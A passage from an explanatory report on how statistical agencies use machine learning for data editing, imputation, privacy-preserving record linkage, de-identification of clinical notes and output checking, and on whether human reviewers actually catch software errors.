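Stavås, Odencrants and Malmros, in *Time series editing using ML*, describe a different detector at Statistics Sweden, which receives tens of thousands of series of figures from banks and other lenders. The detector is a variational autoencoder, a neural network that compresses 12 months of figures into a few numbers and then reconstructs the figures from them. They trained it on series that staff had already validated, so it should reconstruct ordinary patterns well and unusual ones badly. Software flags the latest figure if the squared difference between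 its reported and reconstructed values exceeds 99.5% of the squared differences in a reference period.

With 40,000 series, that cutoff would produce about 200 flags in a typical month. The office chose it to give staff a manageable number, so it reflects their available time more than the number of wrong figures.

The network did badly on series that normally fluctuate a lot. The office added filters to avoid flagging small series and series that had barely changed since the previous period. The second filter will miss cases where a bank resends last month's figure by mistake, because the figure will show no change. Statistics Sweden has put an early version into production for staff to evaluate, but Stavås and colleagues have not yet measured whether it saves any work.

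The ABS is considering similar methods for business data it receives from other agencies. In *Machine learning for anomaly detection in business administrative data for statistical purposes*, Wuolanne, Pocknee and Leinweber (2025) propose combining anomaly scores with measures of a record's importance to choose which records staff review. They also want to use patterns among the flags to write new fixed rules, which seems useful even if many flags are false alarms. They say performance is hard to measure because nobody has a list of the unexpected errors the software should have found.

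### Who gets the phone call

Checking and correcting data can take up to 20% of the resources used to produce a statistic. Selective editing is a way to spend that effort on the errors that would change the published result. A simple version gives each reported value this score:

score = survey weight × |reported value − predicted value| ÷ estimated total

The survey weight is the number of hospitals or clinics that each respondent represents. Suppose an agency estimates one million hospital stays nationally and receives these two reports:

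| | Weight | Reported stays | Predicted stays | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital | 1 | 9,000 | 900 | 0.0081 |
| Clinic | 1 | 30 | 10 | 0.00002 |

With a threshold of 0.001, staff phone the hospital and learn that someone typed an extra zero, but they don't phone the clinic. This is the right choice for the national total, because the hospital's error would raise it by 0.81% and the clinic's would raise it by 0.002%. If the clinic had been sampled to represent 100 clinics, its score would be 0.002 and staff would phone it too.

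The clinic's error could still badly distort a district table. If its district has only one other clinic, which correctly reports 10 stays, the district's total will be 40 instead of 20. An agency that publishes district tables should therefore calculate a second score with the district total as the denominator, which would give the clinic a score of 1.

Small errors can also add up. If 500 clinics use the same faulty software and each reports 20 too many stays, the national total will be 10,000 too high. That is worse than the hospital's error, even though none of the clinics reaches the national threshold.

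The simple score also treats every gap between report and prediction as a probable error. Barragán, Pérez-Bote and colleagues (2025), in *Streamlining business functions in official statistical production with Machine Learning*, use the expected size of the error instead:

score = survey weight × probability of an error × expected size of the error if there is one

Suppose two hospitals of weight 1 each report 1,000 more stays than predicted. One has always been erratic and has a 5% chance of being wrong, while the other is normally steady and has a 60% chance. If any error would be about 1,000 stays, their scores are 50 and 600, and the steady hospital gets the call. (The scores are in stays because this version doesn't divide by the total, which makes no difference to the ranking.)

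Statistics Spain, where Barragán and colleagues work, estimates the probabilities from earlier rounds of a survey. This requires both the original and the corrected answers, so an office that overwrites the originals loses its training data.

### How much work the scores save

Statistics Spain tried the method on the Spanish part of the European Health Interview Survey to find people assigned to the wrong social class, which is derived from their occupation code. A random forest, which averages many decision trees built on random parts of the data, gave each questionnaire a probability of error. Staff reviewed the first 5,000 or so questionnaires regardless of score. The half with the highest probabilities contained about 75% of the misclassified cases.

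If 100 questionnaires in 1,000 are wrong, reviewing the 500 ranked highest finds 75 of them, whereas reviewing 500 in random order would find 50. The ranking is therefore useful, but it leaves 25 errors in the other 500, so it is far from good enough for staff to ignore the rest. The office finished the work later by checking the combined results.

The model also learns from each new batch of reviewed questionnaires. Once staff review only high-scoring questionnaires, errors in low-scoring ones stop entering the training data, and the model can't learn to find them. Also sending staff a small random sample of low-scoring questionnaires would fix this with little extra work.

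*A Score Function to Prioritize Editing in Household Survey Data* (Forteza and García-Uribe, 2025) describes a gradient-boosted model trained on the Spanish central bank's 2017 and 2020 household wealth surveys. Staff had read every interview and phoned some households again about serious problems, such as a missing property or debt. The model used about 275 variables, including how long each set of questions took and the interviewer's written comments, to predict which interviews had needed a second call.

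| Threshold | Interviews sent to staff | Share of those that needed a call | Share of needed calls found |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.35 | 10.1% | 51.5% | 31.2% |
| 0.20 | 25.3% | 36.8% | 55.9% |
| 0.14 | 40.1% | 29.5% | 71.1% |
| 0.10 | 56.8% | 24.6% | 84.1% |

At a threshold of 0.14, staff would read about 401 of every 1,000 interviews and find 118 that needed a call. They would miss about 48 others that also needed one. If they read 401 interviews chosen at random, they would find only about 67 that needed a call.

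The model still performed reasonably well on the 2022 survey. When comparing an interview that staff had marked for a call with one they hadn't, it gave the marked interview a higher score 73% of the time. The figure for the simpler logistic regression was 72.5%, so an office without machine-learning specialists could get nearly all of the benefit.

These figures measure agreement with the bank's staff, who may have missed errors. The most influential variable was the number of days since interviewing began, and early interviews were more likely to need a call. Interviewers make more mistakes at the start, but the bank also reviews more interviews then, so the score may partly predict where staff checked most.

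Barragán and colleagues tested the effect on published estimates, which neither result measures, using 24,363 responses to a survey of service businesses. They added staff corrections in order of score and measured how quickly estimated turnover approached its fully edited value. Starting with the highest scores was more efficient. The test shows how soon an office can stop editing and still get nearly the same answer as full editing, but not whether full editing gives the right answer.

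### Correcting, accepting and filling in

A reviewer can ask the supplier about a flagged value, correct it, accept it, or remove it and estimate a replacement. Agencies differ in how much they will change the data. According to its data quality statement, the AIHW asks the states and territories about possible errors and may receive corrected data, but makes no adjustments of its own. If a state doesn't answer, the suspicious value stays in. The Spanish central bank's staff may delete inconsistent answers when a household can't be reached, and software then fills the gaps.

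Imputation means filling a gap in the data with an estimated value. Using the average, the obvious method, can distort the data. Suppose 40 patients stayed one day, 40 stayed nine days, and another 20 have no recorded length of stay. The average recorded stay is five days. Giving all 20 that value keeps the average the same but adds a group of five-day stays, although no patient is known to have stayed five days. The standard deviation, a measure of spread, falls from 4.0 to about 3.6.

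Filling a gap with the value from a similar patient's record avoids the invented group, but it still makes a guess look like an observation. The Spanish central bank therefore creates several alternative values for each gap, so that an analyst can see how much the results depend on the guesses.

Florian Dumpert of Germany's Federal Statistical Office wrote the report on editing and imputation in UNECE's *Machine Learning for Official Statistics* (2022), a collection from a United Nations project. He and a university colleague are running simulations to find out which methods fill gaps without distorting the original data, according to *A Brief History of AI in Official Statistics*, RC Trust's account of a talk he gave in November 2026.

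Offices also want to use imputation to publish sooner. Barragán Andrés, in *Methodological aspects from use cases in Machine Learning techniques for early imputation*, describes projects in Italy, Germany, Spain and Poland on school enrolment, industrial turnover and tourist accommodation. When a month ends, many businesses have not yet reported. A model estimates each missing figure, and the office calculates its usual statistic from the reported and estimated figures together. Staff can compare each estimate with the figure the business eventually reports, so they can test imputation much better than most error detection.

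### When the strange value is true

All these methods compare new data with past data, so they are least reliable when something new happens. Suppose 50 hospitals each normally admit 100 people with respiratory illness a month, and in an epidemic each admits 400. Software that replaced every figure far from its prediction with the prediction would report 5,000 admissions instead of 20,000.

Reviewers can compare data suppliers before calling any of them. If one hospital reports four times its usual admissions, it has probably made a mistake, but if 50 hospitals report the same rise, it is probably real. A reviewer can quickly confirm that the patients exist by phoning two or three of those hospitals.

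Imputation can hide part of the epidemic even if staff accept every reported value. Hospitals under the most pressure may well report late. If reports from ten of the 50 hospitals are missing and a model fills in the usual 100 admissions for each, the total will be 17,000, which looks plausible but is 15% too low.

A new coding practice is harder to handle. If a hospital starts to count dialysis visits as admissions, its total may triple although no more people are ill. The reviewer should accept the figure, because it reflects what the hospital now counts, and publish a note about the break in the series so that readers are not misled. To do this, the reviewer needs to know why the number changed.

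The Swiss office tried to detect such shifts with the population stability index, which compares the share of records in each category between two years:

PSI = sum over categories of (old share − new share) × ln(old share ÷ new share)

By a common rule of thumb, an office can keep using its model if the value is below 0.1, should investigate if it is from 0.1 to 0.25, and needs a new model if it is higher. The value for the Swiss staff data was about 0.0001.

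The population stability index (PSI) passes 0.25 only when the data change a great deal. If respiratory illness rises from 10% to 15% of hospital admissions, the PSI is about 0.02, so an office using 0.25 as its threshold would take no action during a serious epidemic. The share would have to reach about 30% to pass that threshold. An agency that wants early warning of real changes should check individual categories and set much lower thresholds.

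Retraining the model on recent data helps it adapt, but also teaches it to treat any errors that staff have accepted as normal. AIML4OS is a project in which statistics offices from 16 European Union countries develop machine learning together. The open questions in its *Newsletter 2* (2024) included how often to retrain models, how to evaluate them, and how to move them from testing into production. In spring 2026, halfway through the four-year project, *Newsletter #6* still listed the release of its editing and imputation code as future work, and most of its quality framework was expected by the end of the year.

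## Protecting privacy with software and human checkers

People who review record pairs, job codes or suspicious values do better when they can see more of a person's details, but privacy protection can hide the details they need. The AIHW doesn't say how it uses machine learning to protect privacy. Other agencies and researchers use software to compare records without showing names, to remove names from written notes, and to check results before they leave a secure computer system.

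### Comparing names without showing them

Sometimes two agencies want to link their records but are not allowed to show anyone the names. Each can turn its names into rows of zeros and ones and send the rows to a separate organisation, the linkage unit, which compares them. The rows are usually Bloom filters, which Rohde, Christen and colleagues (2024) call a quasi-standard in *Multi-Layer Privacy-Preserving Record Linkage with Clerical Review based on gradual information disclosure*.

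A Bloom filter starts as a row of zeros. Software cuts a name into overlapping pairs of letters, so "Catherine" becomes CA, AT, TH, HE, ER, RI, IN and NE. A formula called a hash function turns each pair into a position in the row, and the software writes a one there. The same pair always gives the same position. With several hash functions, each pair marks several positions.

The linkage unit measures how far two rows overlap, usually with the Dice coefficient:

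similarity = 2 × ones that both rows share ÷ (ones in the first row + ones in the second row)

"Katherine" shares seven of its eight letter pairs with "Catherine". If there are two hash functions and no two letter pairs land on the same position, each name's row has 16 ones, and the two rows share 14. The similarity is 28 ÷ 32, or 0.875. "Bob" and "Robert" share only the pair OB and score 0.29.

The hash functions depend on a secret key that the agencies share and the linkage unit doesn't have. If it had the key, the unit could encode every name on an electoral roll and look for identical rows.

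Even without the key, the rows can leak identities. Everyone called Smith gets the same surname row, so the most common row in the file is probably Smith. Agencies can prevent this by mixing all of a person's details into one row, but then the linkage unit gets only one score for each pair of records. Rohde and colleagues show what goes wrong with two pairs of records:

| Similarity | Paula Smith and Paul Smith | Peter Cohen and Peter Cohen |
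|---|---|---|
| Forename | 0.8 | 1.0 |
| Surname | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Date of birth | 0.7 | 1.0 |
| City | 1.0 | 0.2 |
| Whole record in one row | 0.82 | 0.82 |

The Smith records belong to two people, while the Cohen records belong to one man who has probably moved. The linkage unit sees only the bottom line, so no threshold can accept the Cohen records as a match and reject the Smith records.

Agencies can also scramble the rows further, a step called hardening. One method cuts a row in half, compares the halves position by position, and writes a one wherever they differ. In Rohde and colleagues' tests, this made the links slightly less accurate.

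*Privacy Preserving Record Linkage (PPRL) at the Department of Health*, from Western Australia's Department of Health, reports that the department still prefers to link on full names and uses encoded linkage when the law or a data supplier's concerns rule that out. One of its three trials, between June 2022 and June 2023, studied medicines taken in pregnancy and needed data from the AIHW. The department writes that encoding does not compromise linkage quality, and cites two earlier evaluations. That may well be true on average, but an evaluation on other files doesn't give the error rate of a new linkage. To measure that rate, someone normally has to check a sample of record pairs.

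### Reviewing pairs with the names masked

When names are shown only as digits, a reviewer cannot recognise Bob as short for Robert. Because the details on the screen strongly influence reviewers' decisions, several groups have tried to find out how few details a reviewer needs.

*An effective privacy enhanced interface to support record linkage decisions* (Kum, Ilangovan and colleagues, 2018) reports an experiment in which 104 participants judged hard pairs of records, such as those of twins, or of a father and son with the same name. For some participants, names and dates were replaced with symbols that marked differences such as swapped names, changed characters or missing values. Participants who saw only symbols got 75% right, while those who saw everything got 84%. Those who saw 30% of the details did about as well as those who saw everything, with no statistically significant difference.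 A study of this size could have missed a small loss of accuracy, but the result suggests that reviewers don't need most of what they normally see.

A later version hid all values at first and let reviewers click to reveal each one. Kum, Ragan and colleagues (2019), in *Enhancing Privacy through an Interactive On-demand Incremental Information Disclosure Interface*, measured disclosure with a score that gives a common name less weight than a rare one, because more people share it. Showing values only when reviewers clicked cut the score to 7.85% of its value under full disclosure, with little or no effect on accuracy or speed.

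In *Privacy-by-design*, Kum, Ragan and colleagues (2025) then tried the tool on real health data. In one project, software found 388 matches in hospital records and left 303 pairs uncertain. Reviewers accepted 232 of those. If they were right, skipping review would have missed 37% of the matches. In a second project, with data from patients' phone apps, it would have missed about 13%. The reviewers opened about 30% of the available details, most often first names and email addresses. Nobody had the correct answers for these pairs, so the projects show that masked review is workable but not how accurate it was.

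Even when the screen is masked, the reviewing organisation's computers still hold the full names. Rohde and colleagues designed a system in which the agencies send less data. The linkage unit first compares whole-record rows. It then asks the agencies for separate rows for each field, but only for uncertain pairs, and each pair is encoded with a new key. At most two records then share a code, so the most common surname can no longer be identified by counting codes. If a pair is still uncertain, a reviewer receives only the fields that are similar but not identical, and these are partly masked. A different organisation should run the first step, because anyone holding both the names and the whole-record rows could use them to decode other people's records. *SecUREmatch*, a 2025 open-source program, implements this design.

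In one test on North Carolina voter records, up to 300 masked reviews raised the average F1 score from 0.838 to 0.909. About a third of that gain came from correcting bad starting thresholds, which the researchers had included on purpose. The best threshold would have given 0.863 without any review. The reviewers were simulated, with a random 20% of their decisions wrong, whereas real reviewers tend to make the same mistakes as each other.

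Reviewers can also work without names if they have other evidence. *Linking data on women in public family law court proceedings* describes a linkage between family court cases and mental health records in South London. Researchers checked the doubtful links by reading clinical notes with the names removed, alongside details of the court case and the children involved. This reverses the usual arrangement, in which linkage staff see names but no diagnoses. It hides the women's identities, but reviewers still read about a very painful time in their lives.

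### Removing names from clinical notes

Before researchers can read such notes, software has to find the identifying details. In the sentence "Mrs Rossi's daughter Anna rang from Leeds on 3 May", a tagging model labels each word, marking Rossi and Anna as names, Leeds as a place and 3 May as a date. The model learned to do this from notes that people marked up by hand. Fixed patterns find details with a regular format, such as phone numbers. The software then replaces each detail with a label such as "[NAME]" or with an invented substitute.

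A general language model can also remove identifiers from a note by following written instructions. It can list the identifiers for other software to delete, or it can rewrite the whole note without them. Rewriting is riskier because the model may change other parts of the note. In *Benchmarking transformer-based models for medical record de-identification*, Kuo, Soltan and colleagues (2025) found that one small, older model invented medical histories and treatment advice.

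Recall is the share of identifiers that the software removes, and precision is the share of its removals that were identifiers. Kuo and colleagues had clinicians mark up 3,650 records from an English hospital group. Microsoft's commercial service did best overall, with a recall of 95.0%. In *Institution-Specific LLM Prompting Recovers PHI* (August 2026), Palacios, Neeley and colleagues reported on 100 notes about children with cancer in Houston. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the best balance of recall and precision, with a recall of 96.0%. A purpose-built tool from Stanford had a recall of 75.9%, but the researchers withheld the list of each patient's details that it normally also gets, to make the comparison even.

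The highest of these figures comes from combining methods. In *A local language model layered with rule-based and neural detectors*, Burkin (2026) removed anything flagged by fixed patterns, a clinical tagging model or a language model. This found 98.9% of identifiers in a set of nursing notes, missing 10 of 889, and 95.3% in hospital discharge summaries. But precision was only about 54% on the nursing notes, so nearly half of the removals were ordinary text, and a researcher might lose the name of a drug or a disease.

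Burkin also asked the language model to check its own findings, and it rejected about a quarter of the true identifiers. The check worked much better when the language model could reject only some of the tagging model's findings, and never a place or an organisation. That raised precision by about 12 points and lost two of 844 identifiers. An agency shouldn't replace a second reader with a model's check of its own work.

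### What human readers miss

People miss identifiers too. When the clinicians in Kuo and colleagues' study were measured against each other, their recall was 98.6%. They differed only when one had overlooked something, and they always agreed once it was pointed out. In clerical review of record pairs, by contrast, experienced people can study the same evidence and disagree. A second reader should therefore help a lot with notes, provided the two don't overlook the same things.

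Palacios and colleagues' language models removed 414 items that the human annotators had not marked. An expert reviewed 49 of these, from the ten notes with the most disagreement, and found that all were real identifiers, such as abbreviations for the hospital. The other 365 may include false alarms, but the human annotations, which served as the correct answers in this test, were clearly incomplete.

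Staff can be more useful before the software runs, by listing the kinds of local identifiers it should remove. A hospital employee can write that list in an afternoon, and it applies to every note. Sonnet had missed 61 local identifiers, such as building names and pager numbers, but it missed 13 when the researchers named four such categories in its instructions. Precision fell from 88% to 81%, partly because the reference answers were incomplete, so some correct removals were counted as mistakes.

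Overall recall can also be high when software misses the identifiers that matter most. Of 6,901 names in Kuo and colleagues' records, only 31 belonged to patients and nearly all the rest belonged to staff, so software could miss every patient's name and still remove 99.6% of names. The Microsoft service missed nearly 9% of medical record numbers, each of which identifies one patient to anyone who can look it up. In a much smaller French test, *ClinFly* removed 443 of 449 identifiers, but three of the six it missed were a mother's maiden name.

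### One name in a thousand

Removing nearly all the names from a large collection of records can still leave many behind. Dorémus, Russon and colleagues (2025), in *Harnessing Moderate-Sized Language Models for Reliable Patient Data Deidentification*, worked with 425,680 emergency department notes from Bordeaux. Their sample suggests that the notes contain about 79,000 names. Missing one name in a thousand would leave about 79 in the notes.

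The best model left a name in four of 3,000 test notes, three of them staff names and one a patient's. At that rate, about 570 notes in the whole collection would still contain a name, including about 140 with a patient's name. The patient estimate is based on a single case, so the real number could be anywhere from a handful to nearly 800. One person spending 30 seconds on each note would need about two years to read them all, and would also miss some names.

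A name that the software misses does not necessarily identify anybody. Ford, Pillinger and colleagues (2025), in *What is the patient re-identification risk from using de-identified clinical free text*, argue that the remaining risk is close to zero because three things have to go wrong. The software must miss an identifier, a reader must realise that it is real, and someone with bad intentions must have access to the notes. If the software has replaced most names with invented ones, a reader will struggle to tell that "Rossi" is the one it missed. Ford and colleagues cite two studies in which even clinicians could hardly pick out the real names.

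The argument is persuasive for notes that stay on a secure system with vetted users, which is where the authors want them kept. It would be much weaker for notes on the open internet. The substitutes also make review harder, because research environments usually ask users to report any identifier they find, and an honest user can't tell the real Rossi from a substitute either. Some details identify people without any name. Ford and colleagues give the example of a patient who lives on the 14th floor of a council block with a broken lift. A tagging model has no label for that, and nobody can calculate how many such clues a large collection of notes contains.

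### Checking results before they leave

In a secure research environment, approved researchers analyse records on the agency's own system and can take away only their results. *SACRO*, a page from the British research programme DARE UK, states that two expert staff typically check each result before release, which is expensive and delays researchers.

The most familiar privacy risk is a small count. If a table shows two people with hepatitis C in a village, each of them can work out that there is one other. Agencies therefore set a minimum count, often ten, for published tables.

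A total can also reveal the approximate size of its largest contribution. Suppose 12 clinics receive £10 million between them. One gets £8 million, another gets £1.4 million and the other ten share £0.6 million. The total meets a minimum of ten contributors, but the second clinic can subtract its own £1.4 million and learn that the largest clinic received at most £8.6 million. Statisticians call this dominance. One common test flags a total if its two largest contributors make up 90% or more of it, and here they make up 94%.

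Differencing is harder to catch, because each table looks safe by itself. Suppose two researchers publish figures for the same clinic:

| | Patients | With hepatitis C | Without |
|---|---|---|---|
| First study, all adults | 48 | 13 | 35 |
| Second study, adults under 85 | 47 | 12 | 35 |
| Difference, adults aged 85 or over | 1 | 1 | 0 |

No count in either study is below ten, but anyone who knows the clinic's only patient over 84 can subtract one row from the other and learn that patient's diagnosis.

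### What ACRO decides

*A Multi-Language Toolkit for the Semi-Automated Checking of Research Outputs* (Preen, Albashir and colleagues, 2022) describes free software for this work. A researcher types "acro" in front of an ordinary command for a table or a regression. The ACRO program runs the analysis, tests the result for small counts and dominance, and marks it as passed, failed or in need of review. The researcher can also have it blank out unsafe cells. SACRO, the wider toolkit, adds a screen that shows the agency's checker each result with its problems highlighted. The agency sets the limits for the tests, which follow fixed rules and use no machine learning.

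A pass means only that the result met the minimum tests. The human checker still makes the final decision, including on failed results for which a researcher has requested an exception. The software requires a reason for the request but can't assess whether it is valid. In Preen and colleagues' demonstration, it records the reason "Trust me, I'm a professor!"

Some exceptions to the privacy checks are justified. ACRO flags zeros in tables by default, and a person has to decide which ones are a privacy risk. A zero is a risk if it reveals that nobody in a district earns above a certain amount, but not if it shows that nobody born without an organ developed cancer in that organ.

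ACRO does not check for differencing. It tests each result as the researcher produces it, and to check for differencing it would need to find every related table. A human checker may remember a similar table from last month, but probably not one that a colleague approved three years ago. With 1,000 published tables, there are almost 500,000 pairs to compare. Blanking out cells can also create a new differencing risk. If the software removes a small group and recalculates the total, anyone who finds the full total elsewhere can subtract the new total from it to get the small group's figure.

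The evidence on how well the tool works is thin. *Semi-Automated Checking of Research Outputs (SACRO)*, the project's 2023 final report by Smith, Albashir and colleagues, includes an account from the Grampian Data Safe Haven in Scotland. Its staff ran the software on old projects and found it as accurate as a human checker. They gave no error rates for the software and no figure for how often human checkers miss something, and the comparison needs both. Green's *Testing SACRO in the wild*, a progress report from the team, describes some trial users whose software was too old to run the tool and others who used commands it didn't recognise. The team was still surveying researchers about waiting times, so any time saving is unconfirmed.

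The project also produced DARE UK's *Consensus Statement on the use of Automation when Checking the Disclosure Risk* (2023), a set of principles for automated checking. The ONS was among the first organisations to adopt it. Smith and colleagues say the software is meant to be an extra pair of eyes for staff.

### When the result is a trained model

Researchers increasingly want to take away trained models, which are much harder to check than tables. A checker can count the people behind each cell of a table. A model may consist of millions of numbers with no obvious link to any individual, yet still retain some information from the records it was trained on.

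A decision tree can reveal a patient's diagnosis. Suppose a tree splits patients by age, then district, then sex, and one branch ends with only one patient, a 91-year-old woman with hepatitis C. Anyone who has the model can enter her age, district and sex and read off her diagnosis. This is the same disclosure as in the differencing table, but it is in a file that no checker can read at a glance.

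Other models leak personal information less directly. In a membership inference attack, someone enters a person's details and checks whether the model's prediction is unusually confident, as predictions often are for records in the training data. If the training data covered only patients of an HIV clinic, learning that someone's record was used reveals that they attended the clinic.

Smith and colleagues built tools that run such attacks on a model and write a risk report for staff. For models based on decision trees, they could predict quite accurately which settings would be unnecessarily risky. Risk was only weakly related to how well the model did its job, so a researcher can often choose a safer version without losing much performance. Their methods did not yet extend to more complex models. They also noted research from 2023 which found that many claims about membership inference were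 greatly exaggerated. But even when the average risk is low, the risk can be high for people with unusual records, such as the woman of 91, and disclosure control exists largely to protect them.

The checker has to interpret the report, but Butler-Cole and Davy warned in the project's technical report that research environments lacked the staff or skills to assess trained models. DARE UK's SACRO programme now offers tools for AI models from the start of a project, which is a better time to raise the problem than after a researcher has spent a year training a model.

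### Where a person can still look at everything

Output checking is the only task here where a person could realistically inspect every item, so a promise like the AIHW's that people review all outputs could be literally true of it. The checker sees the whole table, has time to ask the researcher about it, and can refuse to release it. But the privacy risk may lie in another table, or inside a model that nobody can read.

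People can recognize identifiers in clinical notes but can't read the whole collection, so reviewers do more good by listing local identifiers and checking samples than by reading note after note. In encoded linkage, there may be few enough uncertain pairs for people to review, but the agency has deliberately hidden much of the evidence they would use. It has to choose how much accuracy to give up to hide names from reviewers. The masked-review experiments suggest that it can hide about 70% of the details with little loss of accuracy.

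## Whether a human check catches the machine's mistakes

Human review can add errors as well as remove them. In a hypothetical example, software assigns 10,000 codes and gets 100 wrong. Reviewers check all 10,000 codes and correct 60 of the wrong ones, but they also change 0.5% of the 9,900 right ones, which adds about 50 new errors. The review therefore reduces the total only from 100 errors to about 90.

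Whether review helps depends on these quantities:

- **e** is the share of outputs that are wrong before review.
- **c** is the catch rate, the share of wrong outputs that reviewers put right.
- **f** is the false-overturn rate, the share of right outputs that reviewers change.

As a share of all outputs, review removes e × c errors and adds (1 − e) × f. It therefore helps only if

c ÷ f > (1 − e) ÷ e

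In the example, the left side is 0.6 ÷ 0.005, or 120, and the right side is 99, so review barely helps. If the software's error rate had been 0.8% instead of 1%, the right side would have been 124, and the same reviewers would have made the file worse. As software improves, reviewers have to be more careful, or they will add more errors than they remove.

The condition is much easier to meet for doubtful items. If 40% of outputs are wrong, the catch rate only has to be more than 1.5 times the false-overturn rate. This is a good reason, apart from cost, to send staff only the uncertain record pairs.

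### Override rates and catch rates

The easiest measure of reviewers to record is their override rate, the share of outputs they change. In the example, they change 110 of 10,000 codes, or 1.1%. A reviewer who changed 110 codes at random would have the same override rate, but would fix about one error and introduce 109 new ones, leaving about 208 errors.

An agency that published its override rate would show that its reviewers sometimes disagree with the software. To show that the reviewers are right to disagree, the agency needs their catch rate and false-overturn rate, which it can measure only on items whose correct answers it knows from another source.

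### Seeing the first answer

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion when one should not. Anchoring is a broader effect in which any first answer pulls a person's judgement towards it. Statistics offices encountered anchoring long before machine learning, when they had coders check other coders' work.

*Cognitive aspects of dependent verification in survey operations* (Lyberg, Eckman and colleagues, 2012) reports experiments in which checkers could see the original result. Checkers of codes missed at least half of the errors. Checkers of housing lists added only 81% of the homes that the first list had left out. If 1% of codes are wrong and checkers catch half of those errors, review reduces the number of errors only if checkers overturn fewer than about one in 200 correct codes.

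An older experiment compared several kinds of check on the same records. Harris and French (1980), in *A Methodological Study of Quality Control Procedures for Mortality Medical Coding*, used about 9,000 American death certificates that staff had coded in 1974 and 1975. Other coders then checked every certificate, and each kind of check gave a different estimate of how many of the original codes were wrong:

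| Checker | Codes the checker could see | Estimated error rate |
|---|---|---|
| Expert working alone, adjusted for her own errors | none | 4.27% |
| Two further coders, with the majority of three taken as correct | none | 3.75% |
| One good coder | the original coder's | 3.67% |
| Expert | the original coder's and one other's | 3.05% |

Harris and French considered the first figure the best estimate of the truth. The experts came from the same panel of six, but the one who saw other people's codes reported an error rate more than a quarter lower than the one who saw none, so expertise evidently doesn't protect people from anchoring. Seeing the codes also had some benefit, since Harris and French put the experts' own error rates at 0.56% with the codes in view and 1.26% without.

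The good coders in the third row did much better than Lyberg and colleagues' results would suggest. Harris and French doubted that this would last in everyday work. These coders knew they were part of a special project and that someone would check their work. Checkers in earlier years had known that almost nobody would check theirs. The study also counted every change the coders made as an error by the original coder, which the usual procedure did not.

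This evidence carries over well to classification coding because trained staff were applying official lists to real records. The main difference is that the first code came from a colleague, and people may trust software either more or less than a colleague.

### When the first answer comes from AI

In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) asked 2,784 people recruited online in the United States to check figures that an AI had supposedly extracted from companies' emissions tables. The researchers had written the suggestions themselves, so they controlled which ones were wrong and how. Each participant checked ten, and the researchers scored the last seven, four of which were wrong.

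The catch rate depended heavily on the kind of error. Participants caught 82% of errors such as confused digits and about 77% of figures taken from the wrong year or category, but only 31% of errors they had to apply the rules in the instructions to recognise. On one table, the suggestion was right but participants needed specialist knowledge to see why, and only 21% accepted it.

Occupation and cause-of-death codes often depend on rules of this kind. Trained coders know their rules far better than someone who has just read three screens of instructions, so they should catch more than 31%. But an agency that measures its reviewers on typing errors will probably overestimate how well they catch the machine's mistakes.

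Beck and colleagues also required half of the participants to enter the correct figure whenever they rejected a suggestion. The extra work made these participants reject less, so they missed more errors, which the researchers present as a danger. But they also rejected fewer correct suggestions, and their overall accuracy was slightly higher, at 68% against 66%, though this difference disappeared in a fuller statistical model. In a file where only 1% of outputs are wrong, a one-point fall in the false-overturn rate improves accuracy as much as a 99-point rise in the catch rate, so requiring a correction would probably help there.

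The same reasoning applies to the finding that people with a low opinion of AI were more accurate. They missed fewer errors but rejected more correct suggestions, which improves accuracy overall when more than half of the suggestions are wrong. On a file with few errors, they might well do worse than people with a high opinion of AI. Offering a bonus to the most accurate tenth made no clear difference, and neither did making the first three suggestions all correct or all incorrect.

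The experiment had no group that worked without suggestions, so it can't show how much the suggestions changed people's answers. *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025) found anchoring when crowdworkers received a language model's suggestions on a deliberately ambiguous task. Vague job descriptions are ambiguous in a similar way. It is still unclear whether experts would resist such suggestions better.

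In statistical review, errors are usually rare and the work goes on for weeks, and neither experiment matched those conditions. Psychologists who study visual search, such as looking for weapons in X-rays of luggage, find that people miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare. If the software is right 99% of the time, a coder who accepts everything will be too, and will finish sooner than one who checks. Beck and colleagues acknowledge that their task may have been too short to show the effects of fatigue.

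### Accepting the advice that suits

Some reviewers neither trust the machine's output readily nor check it carefully. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues ran an experiment for the Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's scientific service, which they report in *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*. They recruited 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany, who each made 12 choices between two applicants for a job or a loan. The applicants were real people who had earlier done timed arithmetic or played a game about repaying money, and the professionals' pay depended on how one of their chosen applicants had performed.

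About a third of the professionals decided alone. Another third received recommendations from a "fair" AI that ignored gender and nationality. The rest received recommendations from an AI that used both and favoured men and Germans, and the researchers warned them that relying on it might lead them to discriminate.

The professionals were no more likely to follow the fair AI than the discriminatory one. They followed neither closely, choosing the applicant with the clearly better grade only about 55% of the time, although most would have earned more by always following the AI. Even so, their oversight didn't keep the discriminatory AI's bias out of the decisions. Professionals who decided alone somewhat favoured women, while those with the discriminatory AI favoured men.

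Gaudeul and colleagues' results show that people's own preferences affected their choices just as much with no AI as with the fair AI. This qualifies their conclusion that people overrode the fair AI to suit those preferences. Gaudeul and colleagues also cite earlier research, including work on front-line public officials, in which people trusted AI more when it confirmed what they already thought.

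This evidence applies less well to statistical work than the coding experiments do, because a coder has no applicant to like or dislike and no obvious reason to prefer one industry code to another. Expectations could still have a similar effect in clerical review. If Dharmawimala and colleagues are right about mental pictures of a match, a reviewer who doesn't expect surnames to change might agree without checking further when the software wrongly rejects matches for married women.

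### Ben Green's objection

Many governments respond to worries about algorithms by requiring a person to oversee them. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021), Ben Green argues that people can't do what these policies expect. By his reading, the vast majority of research shows that human overseers do not reliably protect against an algorithm's errors, biases or inflexibility. He also argues that requiring oversight anyway can give officials a false sense of security about adopting a flawed system, and make vendors and policymakers less accountable for the harm it causes.

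The second point is more troubling for data agencies. A minister who is promised that people will review all outputs may approve software that nobody has tested properly. When something goes wrong, a clerk who had 30 seconds to check each record can be blamed.

An agency can design and measure human review like any other part of its work. Lam and colleagues match the choice of record pairs to the purpose of the review. Staff who settle doubtful pairs should mostly see pairs close to the threshold, with a small sample of other pairs to monitor the rest. A comparison of error rates between ethnic groups needs a minimum number of pairs from each group. Pairs for training new software should be as varied as possible, and a few mistakes in the labels matter less for this purpose.

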